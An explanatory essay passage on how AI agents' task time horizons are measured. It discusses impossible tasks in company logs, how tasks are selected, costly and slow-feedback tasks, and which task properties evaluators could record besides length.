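METR's researchers checked that a person could do every task in their first suite. People rarely check this before giving an agent a task at work. A researcher may ask for a speed-up that the hardware can't deliver, or for a fix to a fault in someone else's system. Such requests limit the success rate however good the agent is, and they distort the 80% horizon most. If 20% of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent only just reaches 80%.

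The table shows what OpenAI's October figures would imply about the remaining tasks if a fixed share in each band were impossible.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | about half an hour |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 1.3 hours |

At a 30% share, removing the impossible tasks makes the 80% horizon nearly five times as long. Naam's article includes a response to this objection too. A company could measure the share by having engineers review a random sample of failures.

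Failing an "impossible" task shouldn't count against the agent if nobody could have done it. But the failure should count if the agent lacked a password or didn't know what the researcher wanted, because an employee would have asked a colleague and carried on. An agent that can't do that is less able to work alone.

#### Selection of tasks, and of companies

A company's logs record what people ask for in a session, which may not be a whole project. A researcher who spends 100 hours building something with an agent's help might make 40 requests, each counted as a short task. The logs could then contain few long tasks even if the agent could have done the whole project from one instruction. But people probably avoid delegating work they expect the agent to fail at, which makes the agent look better than it would on a random sample of tasks.

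Another reply to Naam is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That could explain part of the gap between company data and the best models anywhere, but not the factors of 33 and 41, because Naam calculated those by comparing each company's data with that company's own models. Naam used little if any Anthropic data because the company hasn't published comparable figures. When METR examined AI's effect on research at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

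Together, these explanations could account for the whole gap, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. A company could find out with about 50 tasks, drawn at random from all the work on its researchers' lists before anyone decides what to delegate. Engineers would remove the impossible tasks, contractors would time some of the rest, and agents would attempt every task without interruption. If the 50% horizon were still two hours, most of the gap would be real.

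### Costly tasks and slow feedback

METR's longer tasks provide more direct evidence that length doesn't fully capture difficulty. Kinniment and colleagues found that agents did somewhat worse on costlier tasks than on cheaper ones of equal length, and that results on the costlier tasks were closer to OpenAI's. Part of the gap between tests and company data may therefore exist because test suites contain too many cheap tasks. Other suites probably have the same bias, since evaluators on limited budgets tend to choose cheap tasks.

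A task can be costly because its specialists charge a lot, because it needs expensive computing, or because a mistake does damage. High wages alone shouldn't make a task harder for an AI. Expensive computing probably does, because an agent with the budget for three experiments has to choose them much better than one with the budget for three hundred. An evaluator who records only the total cost can't tell these cases apart.

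Models also showed worse judgement than experts on METR's tasks where feedback is slow or unclear. In one kind of task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another kind of task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models are getting better at this kind of work. On evaluation design, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. None of the designs were useful to METR, so the bar must be lower than that. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will stay hard to establish, presumably in part because each data point depends on a few people's opinions.

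When feedback is slow, agents can't keep correcting their mistakes as they do on software tasks. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of choosing the right design for an experiment. If each result arrives within an hour, it can make five independent attempts in a day, with an 83% chance that at least one is right. If each result takes three weeks, it effectively gets one attempt. A person faces the same delay, but years of seeing which designs worked may give them a better chance of choosing well the first time.

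Companies also find it easier to train models where feedback is quick. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue. A model's horizon on checkable tasks can therefore grow quickly while its judgement on other tasks of the same length improves more slowly. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and welcomed METR's move towards testing models on them.

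### What to record besides length

A difficulty anchor should therefore include properties of the task that the hours don't capture. Evaluators can measure most of them with little extra effort while collecting times or estimates.

| Property | What to record |
|---|---|
| Clarity of the goal | How often two experts, grading separately, agree on whether a piece of work passes |
| Speed of feedback | Time between a decision and the first reliable sign that it was right or wrong |
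| Cost of mistakes | Hours and money needed to undo the most likely serious error, or a note that nobody can undo it |
| Need for context | Working time for a newcomer and for someone who already knows the project |

An agent's success at rebuilding a program would be poor evidence that it can design a safety test, even if each task would take a skilled person 100 hours. In the first task, the agent can run the original program and has thousands of tests to check its work against. Graders would nearly always agree on the result, feedback takes seconds, and the agent can undo any mistake by restoring an old version of the code. In the second, the agent designs a test that a company will use for a year. Experts may disagree about whether the design is good, its faults may take months to appear, and by then the company may have released a model because of the test's results.

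An evaluator with enough tasks can fit one curve to those with quick feedback and another to those with slow feedback. If a model's 50% horizon is 100 hours on the first group and 10 hours on the second, publishing both is more useful than publishing one average, because the average would depend on how many tasks of each kind the suite contained. An evaluator with only a few long tasks can at least list which successes came from tasks with slow feedback.

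Adding up subtask estimates leaves out much of the difficulty of an unclear goal, because whoever splits the project has already decided what each piece should do and how to check it. It also makes feedback look faster than it is, because each piece gets its own check.

Experts may allow for vague goals, delays and mistakes when they estimate, but they combine them all into a single number. One expert might give 100 hours because there is a lot of routine code to write, and another because most of a week will go into finding out what the customer wants. Asking them for the main reasons behind their estimates takes a few minutes and would separate these cases.

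Records of finished projects include the effects of delays and mistakes, but timesheets don't show what caused them. A three-week wait for an experiment may not appear in the person-hours, so the evaluator should record calendar time too. Timesheets also omit informal help from colleagues, which an agent working alone doesn't have. If a developer got stuck and a colleague explained the problem over lunch, the record shows neither the question nor how long the developer would have needed without the answer.

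A model-relative scale usually comes from tasks that a program can score and models can attempt many times cheaply, so it covers few tasks where feedback is slow or mistakes are serious. It may also give the same score to a task that needs difficult reasoning and a task that is missing a file it needs. Better models will probably solve the first, but they may not solve the second until someone supplies the file.
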